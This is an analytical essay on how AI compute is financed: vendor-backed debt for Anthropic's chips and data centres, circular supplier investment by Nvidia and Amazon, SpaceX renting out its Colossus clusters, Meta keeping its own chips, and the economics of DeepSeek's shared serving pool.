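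AI XPV Platform is a separate company with one set of assets, one lease and one set of debts, so lenders don't have to work out what else the borrower owes. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and are due to pay out some $24 billion by the summer of 2027. This keeps the amount they have lent roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

The debt comes in three classes.

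| Class | Amount | Interest | Backed by Broadcom? | Repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom pays what they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The B lenders get any proceeds left over.

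Suppose, for simplicity, that Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. The losses would depend on the price of used chips.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

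The A2 loans pay 5.75 per cent and the B loans 8.5 per cent, partly because Broadcom's promise makes A2 safer and partly because A2 lenders are repaid before B lenders. Without Broadcom, a sale at $20 billion would still return two-thirds of the A1 and A2 lenders' money, while the B lenders would get nothing, so A2 lenders would have accepted less than 8.5 per cent even without the backing. The backing therefore accounts for at most the full gap of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

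The estimate assumes that investors would have lent the same amount without Broadcom, only at a higher rate, but they may have lent less. The deal shows that investors would lend $4.5 billion against Anthropic's payments and the chips alone. It is much weaker evidence that they would have lent $34.5 billion on those terms. Broadcom's backing may have mattered more for the size of the loan than for its interest rate.

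The arrangement lets Anthropic rent what it could not have afforded to buy. If its payments had to repay the whole debt in five equal annual instalments at an average interest rate of 6 per cent, they would come to about $8 billion a year. That is nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but about a tenth of the October 2026 figure.

### Borrowing to build the data centres

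The chips also need data centres, and five more companies, all developers, have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build some with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings from them and provide the space to Anthropic. The developers borrowed before construction began, so these lenders face the risk of late or unfinished buildings as well as unpaid rent.

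At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion and promised to cover the cost of finishing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it opens, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice, by five years each time. Google backs the lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the building, or make a final payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

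The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 per cent, two percentage points more than the A2 loans, even though it is supported by Google, one of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI attributes the higher rate to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support. All of this debt has Google's support, so there is no unsupported class to compare it with.

In both arrangements, lenders put up the cash, Anthropic's payments are meant to repay it, and a supplier absorbs part of the loss if they don't. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing. It moves the risk to companies with longer records and more varied income, but their income is still tied to Anthropic's. The business school Chicago Booth points out that Broadcom's own credit depends on building AI chips. A slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably also reduce the resale value of the racks and Broadcom's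 sales to other customers, so Broadcom might have to cover its part of the loss when it could least afford to.

### When the supplier's money comes back

Broadcom and Google earn more when Anthropic uses more of their chips, which gives them a reason to help it borrow. Critics call such arrangements circular, especially when the supplier also invests cash in its customer. If they are right, record chip sales would be poor evidence that anyone outside the industry wants to pay for AI.

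*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) uses Amazon and Anthropic as its main example. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic bought Amazon's cloud services and chips, so some of the investment returned to Amazon as revenue. The price Amazon paid for its shares also gave later investors a starting point for valuing the company. An ordinary investor would have pressed Anthropic to spend less on compute, but Amazon gained from that spending. By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, using its own models because the shares had no market price. Google similarly invests in Anthropic and sells it computing capacity.

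Grogan expected these valuations to collapse, but stock market investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in November, so Amazon no longer needs its own financial models to value its stake. Grogan's point about incentives is stronger, since cloud companies still profit when the developers they own shares in buy more compute.

The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* describes three ways Nvidia has tried to support OpenAI, one of its largest customers. One was a September 2025 letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centres. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later said this had never been a commitment, and Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. According to Sarah Friar, OpenAI uses the money it raises mainly to buy Nvidia's chips.

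Nvidia's third attempt was to guarantee OpenAI's rent on a ten-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, which OpenAI planned to lease and equip with about $300 billion of Nvidia's chips. Infobae's *Nvidia negociaba financiación multimillonaria para clientes que no podían pagar sus chips* (2026) explains that banks would lend more readily with this guarantee. When the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell by 5 per cent in a day. Nvidia halved the amount before signing in August, though other reports put the final guarantee at $105 billion.

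*Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS study by Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), measured how common these ties are. It examined 1,246 AI companies and found 972 investments by one in another between 2021 and 2025. It counted an investment as circular if one of the two companies also supplied the other at any time in those years. Circular investments made up only 16 per cent of the deals but 46 per cent of their total value. In 64 per cent of the circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

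The 46 per cent includes the full value of any funding round in which a supplier invested, even if its share was small, because Frost and colleagues could see only each round's total size. By that method, OpenAI's entire $122 billion round would count as circular because Nvidia invested $30 billion in it. The figure therefore does not mean that almost half the money went in a circle.

### Who pays for the second order

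Such funding can exaggerate demand. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in gross profit. But it has $4 billion less cash than before, and it holds shares in the developer in exchange for the chips.

How many chips the developer can buy the next year depends on how much its customers pay. If they pay nothing, the developer can't order again without another investment, and the first $10 billion of sales reflected no outside demand. If they pay $4 billion more than its running costs, the developer can buy $4 billion of chips, so the first order overstated lasting demand by $6 billion. If they pay at least $10 billion more than its running costs, the developer can repeat the order with its own money, and the investment only brought the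 purchase forward. The chipmaker's first-year accounts are the same in all three cases.

A guarantee works differently because the cash comes from lenders. The chipmaker receives full payment and spends nothing unless the developer defaults. If that happens, the chipmaker has to return some of the money from a sale it recorded years earlier.

By this test, Anthropic's current purchases are not artificial, because its customers now pay it much more than its compute costs. A few of those customers, such as Microsoft, are also suppliers, but they would have to provide a very large share of its revenue to change the result. OpenAI is closer to the middle case. Its 2026 revenue is likely to be about $15 billion less than its compute bill, and Nvidia's investment alone was twice that gap. OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere, but Nvidia, a supplier, provided enough to keep OpenAI's orders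 growing faster than its sales.

The larger contracts depend much less on suppliers' cash. In February 2026 Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). Even the full investment would cover little more than a third of the combined $138 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion between them when it agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic have to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

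### Is this ordinary supplier credit?

Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay, and Frost and colleagues explain why this can be efficient. A chipmaker or cloud company can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the business is growing, which a bank learns later or not at all, so it can lend safely to customers a bank would refuse. The customer secures a supply of something scarce. In August 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, acknowledged that some people would call the company's support circular financing but said its returns would be excellent, according to Business Today's *Nvidia interim CEO Colette Kress challenged Jensen Huang's AI financing bets*.

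This defence works only if the supplier uses its better information. Broadcom's deal looks careful because it limits the company's losses, releases the loans in stages and includes a group of lenders with no protection, who had to judge Anthropic for themselves. Nvidia's record is worse. It guaranteed more than $100 billion before settling how to assess such deals, so it was not relying on superior knowledge of its customer. Kress had asked colleagues how the company should choose which customers to support, value its guarantees and calculate the return on them. Infobae reports that Huang asked for a method of deciding whether a guarantee was worthwhile only after Nvidia had signed the one for OpenAI.

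Nvidia also had reason to offer generous support, because its largest customers were planning to use other companies' chips and it had committed to buying large quantities of silicon wafers and memory. A bank could turn away a doubtful borrower and lend to somebody else, but if Nvidia did so it would lose a sale, probably to a rival offering its own support.

Supplier credit has gone wrong before. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers lent buyers money to order more equipment, according to Built In. DW notes that circular financing played a part in the crash that followed, although many observers think AI has firmer foundations. Such credit can be ordinary, but it can be dangerous if demand from the final customers falls short.

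### Are lenders still willing?

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that began when Anthropic was much smaller, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can now promise more. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028.

The test was somewhat easier than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI says much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. But the chip deal, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the debt, became public only in June, after Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Lenders who signed then were backing one of the fastest-growing companies in history, and Broadcom was covering most of the risk.

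Since August the evidence has been mixed. A second chip financing, worth $63 billion, followed the first. Broadcom guaranteed a little under three-quarters of it, compared with about 85 per cent of the first, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. That left lenders with more than $15 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee, roughly three times as much as in the first deal. In November SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt for chips.

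Nvidia's attempt at something similar has gone badly. In August it signed an agreement with investment firms, including BlackRock, Brookfield and KKR, to raise $500 billion for its customers over time. The agreement did not oblige the firms to raise anything, and by November they had completed no deals. Huang had offered to cover at most a quarter of a project's cost, but investors wanted more protection because they had grown warier of AI borrowers with low credit ratings.

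Those borrowers include many neoclouds, smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. Nvidia began cutting back its support in October, and Huang told neocloud executives to get more money upfront from customers. Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, may cut further. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered* cites a UBS estimate that a retreat by Nvidia could remove $50 billion or more from the market. Nscale, one of the neoclouds affected, is still negotiating with Nvidia and others over the $45 billion data centre it has agreed to build for Anthropic.

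The Bank of England has also become more worried about borrowing for AI. In July 2026 its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that this borrowing was making it harder for other businesses or governments to raise money. By November the Bank thought the sums might be large enough to push up interest rates around the world, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. It warned that the financing was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread to others. It also said that some private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, had become choosier about data centres.

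Epoch AI is probably right about the largest borrowers for now, since Alphabet, Amazon and Anthropic can still raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. But its conclusion does not extend to every company they rely on. If Nscale can't borrow, Anthropic loses capacity even though its own credit is good. The Bank is also asking what happens after lenders have provided the money. The more of the build-out the market finances today, the more it could lose if the revenue doesn't come.

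### If revenue fell short

A fall in sales would not immediately reduce training, because researchers could use the chips that customers no longer needed. A developer would probably save money first by dropping short-term rentals and ordering less new capacity, so the largest cuts would be to training runs planned for a year or two ahead. The developer could also rent out surplus chips, though its competitors might be doing the same.

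If an AI company ran out of cash, its lenders and suppliers would start to lose money. In Anthropic's chip deal, the B lenders and Broadcom would take the first losses. Many AI companies might be selling equipment at once, which would push its price towards the bottom of the range in the earlier example. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate that new data centres can pay for themselves quickly at current prices and levels of use, but warn that the need to keep replacing hardware adds to the risk if demand weakens. Google would be better placed than most lenders, because it could take over Fluidstack's buildings and use them itself.

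Suppliers would receive fewer orders while having to pay out on their guarantees. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that Nvidia has about $400 billion of financial commitments, according to Business Today's *Could an Nvidia crash trigger another 2008 style financial crisis?* They would not all fall due together. Nvidia's market value is far larger, at about $3.9 trillion, but it isn't cash and would fall sharply in the same slump. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, sees less danger than in a failing bank because Nvidia has no depositors who can suddenly withdraw their money.

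The losses would then reach people who never chose to invest in AI. Pension funds and insurance companies provide most of the money in private credit funds, and banks lend to those funds, as Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* explains. AI companies accounted for more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, up from 17 per cent over the previous five years, according to a Financial Stability Board study described in Sada El-Balad's *هيئة استشارات مالية عالمية تحذر من مخاطر تمويل طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some lenders' collateral may also be worth less than they believe. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS sees a risk that companies have pledged the same asset more than once.

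If the hyperscalers responded by cutting capital expenditure, the cuts would also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. Many firms along the supply chain have borrowed on the assumption that orders will continue, and the BIS warns that they might struggle to replace the lost income and service their debts, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Bańka AI może prowadzić do globalnego kryzysu finansowego*. If one developer defaulted, lenders would demand higher interest from similar projects, which could delay a competitor's next data centre even if its sales were growing.

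In November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. Hedge funds made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank of England found little damage elsewhere. The episode was only a partial test for markets because it involved share prices rather than debts, and no large developer had missed a payment.

If lenders and new shareholders stopped providing money altogether, training budgets would suffer very unevenly. The five hyperscalers could still spend the cash from their own businesses, which was $199 billion in the third quarter, only about 13 per cent less than they actually spent. Some of that cash, however, comes from developers renting their chips. Google and Meta could keep training models at close to their present scale, but they could not keep doubling their spending. OpenAI would have to rely on its reserve and on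 revenue that does not yet cover its compute costs.

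## Spare capacity: Amazon, SpaceXAI and Meta

A company that owns more chips than it needs can rent some of them out, and if it can count on finding customers, it can afford to buy more. The usual precedent is Amazon. According to the popular story, it got into the cloud business by accident, after buying servers for the Christmas rush and renting them to other companies for the rest of the year.

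How much the owner saves depends on the rent. Suppose a fleet of chips costs *C* a year to own and run, and the owner keeps a share *k* for its own work. It rents out the rest at a price *p*, measured as a multiple of what that capacity costs. The owner's own computing then costs it

*C* × [1 − *p*(1 − *k*)].

Suppose a fleet costs $10 billion a year and its owner uses 70 per cent of it. If the rest stands idle, the owner pays the full $10 billion. Renting out the idle part at half its cost reduces the owner's net cost to $8.5 billion, and renting it out at cost reduces it to $7 billion. At a little over three times cost, the rent covers the whole fleet. Any rent above the extra running costs is better than leaving the chips idle, but if the owner has a use for them, the rent has to exceed the value of that use.

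### What Amazon had to spare

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began renting out virtual servers in 2006 under the name Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, has called the story that AWS was set up to rent out Amazon's spare servers a myth. In a remark that Willison quotes, he said AWS would have used up all of Amazon's excess capacity within two months of its launch. Kobie (2010), in *CeBIT 2010*, reported that Vogels was still disputing the story that year, when he assured businesses at a trade fair that their servers would not disappear at Christmas.

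Vogels had a commercial reason to deny the story, since few companies would depend on servers that Amazon might take back every December. But his denial is plausible, because other online shops are also busiest at Christmas, and a cloud made of Amazon's spare servers would have had the least capacity to sell when demand from many of its customers peaked.

Benjamin Black, who co-wrote the internal proposal that led to AWS, also rejects the story. In CIO's *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die*, he says Amazon purpose-built every part of AWS from the first day. In 2003 he and his manager, Chris Pinkham, were trying to make Amazon's infrastructure easier to expand when they realised that outsiders might pay to use the result. They wrote up the idea, Jeff Bezos approved it, and Pinkham led the team that built EC2. According to DP Tribune's *how amazon ec2 grew from a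 notion into a foundational element*, Amazon's thin retail margins had already forced it to become good at running cheap, reliable data centres. The proposal did suggest earning money from infrastructure, but Amazon had yet to build that infrastructure and had only expertise to spare in 2003.

Amazon did later start renting out idle machines. EC2 had one pricing model in 2006 and three by 2010, according to AWS's *Happy 4th Birthday Amazon EC2* (2010). One addition was the spot market, which opened in December 2009. Customers rent unused servers at a large discount, but Amazon can take them back at short notice when a full-price customer needs them. This suits jobs that can stop and restart, such as processing a large batch of images.

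Amazon's spot market sells the use of idle machines, much as in the popular story, but the machines come from a fleet Amazon built to rent out. A cloud company needs spare machines for customers who arrive without warning, and it can earn some revenue from them on the spot market in the meantime.

### Turning a training cluster over to customers

After a cluster finishes a training run, an AI developer can use it to serve the new model to customers. Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so a cluster that trained a model on *D* tokens in 90 days could process about 3*D* tokens in the next 90 days, if it worked equally efficiently. For the earlier hypothetical model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be 30 trillion.

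A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten makes the same argument by counting copies. If a future model took 100 million chips to train but fewer than 100 to run, its developer could run over a million copies on the training hardware as soon as training stopped. The calculation doesn't show that anyone would pay for that much work, and real clusters fall well short of their theoretical capacity.

One reason is that a model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Nvidia's H100 chip can read about 3.3 trillion bytes and perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each parameter takes two bytes, the chip could do about 600 operations while it reads one parameter, but a single request needs only two. To keep the chip busy, the developer has to process about 300 requests together so that they share each reading. Each request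 also needs memory for the text so far, so a chip can handle fewer conversations at once when they are long.

Processing many requests together also makes each customer wait longer for the next word. Nobody is waiting during training, so the developer can choose whichever arrangement uses the chips best. With the efficiencies assumed earlier for training and inference, the cluster would process 12 trillion tokens in 90 days instead of 30 trillion.

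Demand also varies over the day. The blogger Alderson describes how Anthropic's service struggled when Europe and the Americas were both at work. Before it found more chips, Anthropic counted requests between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' usage limits. If peak demand is twice the average, a cluster large enough for the peak is half used on average, and the 12 trillion tokens become 6 trillion. A developer can let its researchers use the spare chips in quiet hours, as DeepSeek does in China.

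Selling even 6 trillion tokens at $4.50 per million, the OpenAI price that Goedecke used in his comparison, would bring in $27 million. That is twice the cost of renting the chips for 90 days, so the conversion can be profitable despite the losses if the developer has enough customers.

But a cluster seldom becomes free when a training run ends. Final runs take only a small part of R&D compute, so many experiments are waiting for the chips, and the next large run may already have begun. When compute is this scarce, "spare" chips are usually ones that somebody else values more than their owner does. Even Google rations compute among its researchers. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI soon after Google cut the compute allotted to one of his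 teams.

### SpaceXAI rents out Colossus

In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in 122 days in a converted factory in the Memphis area. The cluster was for Grok, xAI's family of models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and rented the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts its size at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter.

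On 20 May Anthropic said it would also rent newer GB200 chips in Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). SpaceX's stock market filing from the same day, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

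Google followed within weeks. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Google's contract at $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, and Anthropic's at about 325,000 chips across both sites. Anthropic then ordered more, and is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered everything, according to *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (Business Today, 2026). Anthropic can give notice only after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

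These rents are very high. The May contract comes to about $5.30 per chip per hour and Google's to about $11.50, while Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3. Some of the rented chips are newer and faster than those Denain and Wu had in mind, so the comparison exaggerates the premium. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares revenue per megawatt and finds that SpaceX charges Anthropic three times and Google four times what other providers charge.

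Amazon's spot customers get a discount because Amazon can take their machines back. SpaceX can do the same with 90 days' notice, yet its tenants pay a large premium because they need the chips immediately and can't find as many elsewhere. Anthropic could afford the premium because it spent only about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If its chips cost three times as much, it would spend about 45 cents and keep about 55.

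Few companies could have offered such a deal. As Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain, a neocloud has to find a customer who will commit for several years before it can finance a large cluster. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could manage without such a customer, but they see more value in long-term arrangements that, for example, get customers used to their own chips. SpaceX had a large cluster running and less use for it than it had expected.

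#### Why Colossus 1 was available

SpaceX may be willing to rent out capacity because Colossus 1 was badly suited to training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* summarises a report by the South Korean firm Mirae Asset Securities, which says the cluster contains about 150,000 H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a large training run, the chips work through each step together, so the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. xAI reportedly achieved only 11 per cent of the cluster's theoretical capacity, compared with 40 per cent or more at Meta and Google. Inference doesn't have this problem, because a small group of identical chips can answer a request without waiting for the rest.

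The mixture of chips can explain only part of such a low figure. If a GB200 is five times as fast as either of the older chips, the whole cluster has the capacity of 300,000 older chips. If every chip works at the pace of the slowest, the cluster does the work of only 220,000. Waiting then wastes about 27 per cent of its capacity, which would lower utilisation from 40 per cent to about 29. xAI could also have avoided the problem by training only on its 150,000 H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4.5. Poor software or networking may have been a larger cause, and xAI had moved its main training work to Colossus 2 anyway.

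The mixture also doesn't explain why SpaceX later rented out GB200s in Colossus 2, where Grok 5 was in training at the time. A simpler explanation is that Grok had too few paying customers to fill both sites. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Grok lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in ability and revenue.

SpaceX may have had other motives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and two famous tenants made its AI business look much healthier. Alderson points out that Google is a large shareholder in SpaceX, and that Musk was fighting OpenAI in court when he agreed to help its main competitor. The shortage explains the price, but these motives may have influenced Musk's choice of tenants.

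#### Does the rent pay for the next cluster?

In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion, up from $2.56 billion in the second. The division earns most of its money by renting out data centres rather than from its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's total revenue of $14.58 billion, or about $5 billion. Anthropic says it spent the same amount on short-term compute that quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of the expensive capacity that helped push Anthropic back to an operating loss.

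Alderson estimates that the contracts with Anthropic and Google would repay the roughly $40 billion cost of the clusters in about 18 months, before running costs and depreciation. He puts electricity at no more than about 1 per cent of Anthropic's payments. The payback estimate does not include Anthropic's later order, which brings in more rent but also uses more chips.

SpaceX is spending more on new capacity than it collects in rent. Its AI division's capital expenditure was $15.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Anthropic and Google, which paid the division nothing before May, will together pay about $4 billion a month at full delivery, or $12 billion a quarter. That would cover about three-quarters of the division's capital expenditure at the second-quarter rate, with nothing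 left for staff, power or Grok.

The income is also much less secure than that from the five-year lease behind Anthropic's TPU deal. Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX can count on only the next 90 days of Anthropic's rent. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warns that customers could leave as soon as cheaper capacity appears. They would have good reason to, since they pay several times the usual price. Lenders were still willing to finance SpaceX's chips in November, but they may also have been reassured by its rocket and satellite businesses.

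### Meta keeps its chips

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the option of renting out chips as a reason to buy more. He said in May 2026 that companies asked almost every week to buy compute from Meta for more than it had paid. He said Meta had a use for all of its compute but could sell some if it had built too much. Mint's *Meta's 'AI overbuild' finds a buyer* quotes him as saying this option was "partially what gives us confidence in investing in building this out".

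Meta's shares rose by more than 10 per cent after Bloomberg reported on 1 July that the company was developing a cloud business to sell excess compute. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that have Meta as a customer, fell by 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026).

Anthropic had proposed a deal in June under which it would have paid Meta up to $10 billion over two years in monthly instalments, and either company could have ended the deal early, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, Anthropic in talks for potential $10 billion compute lease deal*. The talks were complicated because Meta did not already have a business that sold compute. A source cited in Duffy (2026), *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure*, called the reported figures speculative.

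Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Meta to sign with Anthropic soon. They calculated that 200 megawatts could bring in $10 billion a year at SpaceX's prices. They also thought Meta would keep buying compute as fast as it could, because it had so many ways to use any surplus. That included buying more from neoclouds and other outside suppliers, which now provide most of the capacity Meta adds. Meta would then rent chips for years at ordinary prices and sublet some of them for a few months at a time at several times the price. This is very profitable during a shortage, but when the shortage ends, the tenants can leave and Meta still has to pay its suppliers.

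By the end of July, Zuckerberg had become less keen on selling compute. He told analysts that it was a big opportunity, but that "selling intelligence" would keep earning a significantly higher margin. Khaleej Times' *Meta's splurge on AI lays bare its compute conundrum* (2026) reports that Meta's shares fell more than 9 per cent the next day. Meta's free cash flow for the quarter had dropped by 91 per cent, to $784 million, which gave investors a reason to prefer immediate income from renting out compute over higher margins later.

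In October the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had shelved the plan to rent compute to Anthropic. Amodei had called Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, to ask for chips. Meta discussed the request internally and decided against it for the time being, according to Sina's *消息称Meta已搁置向Anthropic出租AI算力的计划* (2026). By then Meta's new Muse models had revived its AI business, and it needed more compute itself. Renting chips to Anthropic would also have helped a competitor.

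Meta's third-quarter results support this explanation. Its Muse agent had gained 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, and Zuckerberg said the agent needed so much computing power that expanding to other countries would take time. Meta also uses AI to choose advertisements. It told investors that better models and a better understanding of users had helped raise clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3 per cent, as TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports.

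The advertising gains already bring in money, but most of the revenue Meta hopes for from the Muse agent has yet to arrive. The Standard's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that Meta expects its AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027. Zuckerberg may be right that selling intelligence is more profitable than selling compute, as Anthropic's margins suggest. But Anthropic already had the customers when it agreed to pay SpaceX's prices, while Meta is keeping its chips for customers it has yet to persuade to pay.

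The rental deal Meta turned down would have brought in at most $5 billion a year, less than 4 per cent of the $135 billion to $145 billion it expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. The option to rent out its chips is worth more to Meta as insurance than as a source of income. If Muse fails while demand for AI stays strong, Meta can rent its chips to a more successful developer, as SpaceX did. This insurance would be worth very little if demand fell across the industry, because few developers would want to rent.

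Meta is also acquiring the skills to run a cloud business. In November it named Dave Brown as its next head of infrastructure, according to News India Times' *Meta's Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026). Brown spent nearly two decades at AWS and oversaw its computing services. Meta also needs someone with his experience to manage its own data centres, so the appointment doesn't mean it has revived the plan.

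### When the tenant is a competitor

SpaceX fits the popular Amazon story better than Amazon does, because it rented out hardware it had bought for its own products. But the story leaves out the effect on competition. Anthropic and Google use SpaceX's chips to provide the same kind of service as Grok, and they already have far more paying customers than Grok does. They compete with SpaceX more directly than a shop that rents Amazon's servers competes with Amazon, since the shop may sell just a few of the same things.

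Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to relax its usage limits. If it used all the chips in the May contract to serve paying customers and kept 55 cents of each dollar after serving costs, its monthly rent of $1.25 billion would support about $2.8 billion of monthly revenue. That would leave Anthropic more than $1.5 billion a month for other costs and its next models, which is more than SpaceX receives in rent. SpaceX can spend the rent on a new cluster, but Anthropic, which competes with Grok, will also have more money.

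High rents also make the owner's own training runs more expensive. If SpaceX took back all the chips it is due to rent to Anthropic and used them for a 90-day run, it would give up about $9.3 billion in rent, more than ten times the highest cost estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. The run would be much larger than GPT-4.5's, but the resulting model would still have to earn more than the lost rent. That would be hard for a developer with few customers, and a company that judged every training run this way might gradually shift from training models to renting out its chips. Alderson thinks xAI already looks more like a property company with a frontier developer attached.

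The arrangement is also risky for the tenant. About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went to SpaceX, though SpaceX supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's chips because it charged a high price. The May contract allowed either company to cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX has little reason to do so while Grok is far behind. If Grok caught up, SpaceX would want its chips back just as Anthropic was facing a stronger competitor. Anthropic would then have three months to replace them, and data centres usually take years to build.

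## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers: training on little revenue

A company with spare chips can also use them itself instead of renting them out. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses one pool of machines to serve customers by day and gives part of it to its researchers at night. DeepSeek described this arrangement in a technical overview in early 2025 and reported a "cost profit margin" of 545 per cent for one day of service. That figure, which made headlines such as The Edge Malaysia's *China's DeepSeek says theoretical profit margin is 545% for its AI models* (2025), is a markup on hypothetical sales.

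### One pool of machines, two uses

At the time, DeepSeek was serving V3, a general-purpose model, and R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Each layer of these models contains 256 blocks of parameters called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. This saves computation but makes it harder to keep the chips busy. About 300 simultaneous requests would fill a chip running an ordinary model, but in DeepSeek's models they would give each expert only about nine tokens to process. DeepSeek therefore needs nearly 10,000 requests at once, and it collects them by spreading the experts over many machines. Each group that generates answers uses 18 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, while each group that processes prompts uses four.

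During the day, DeepSeek ran these groups on every machine in the pool. At night, when fewer people used the models, it shut some of them down and gave the machines to research and training. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, serving used 278 machines at its peak and 226.75 on average. If the pool had 278 machines, researchers had about 51 of them on average, or 18 per cent of the pool.

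That is too little for a large training run. The hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs almost 7 million chip-hours, which 51 machines would take nearly two years to supply. The night hours are more useful for experiments and generating training data.

### The 545 per cent margin

DeepSeek calculated what it would have earned that day if it had charged R1's price for every token. It charged less for input it had already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation.

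| | Quantity | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input | 342 billion tokens | $0.14 per million | $47,880 |
| New input | 266 billion tokens | $0.55 per million | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion tokens | $2.19 per million | $367,920 |
| **Theoretical income** | | | **$562,100** |
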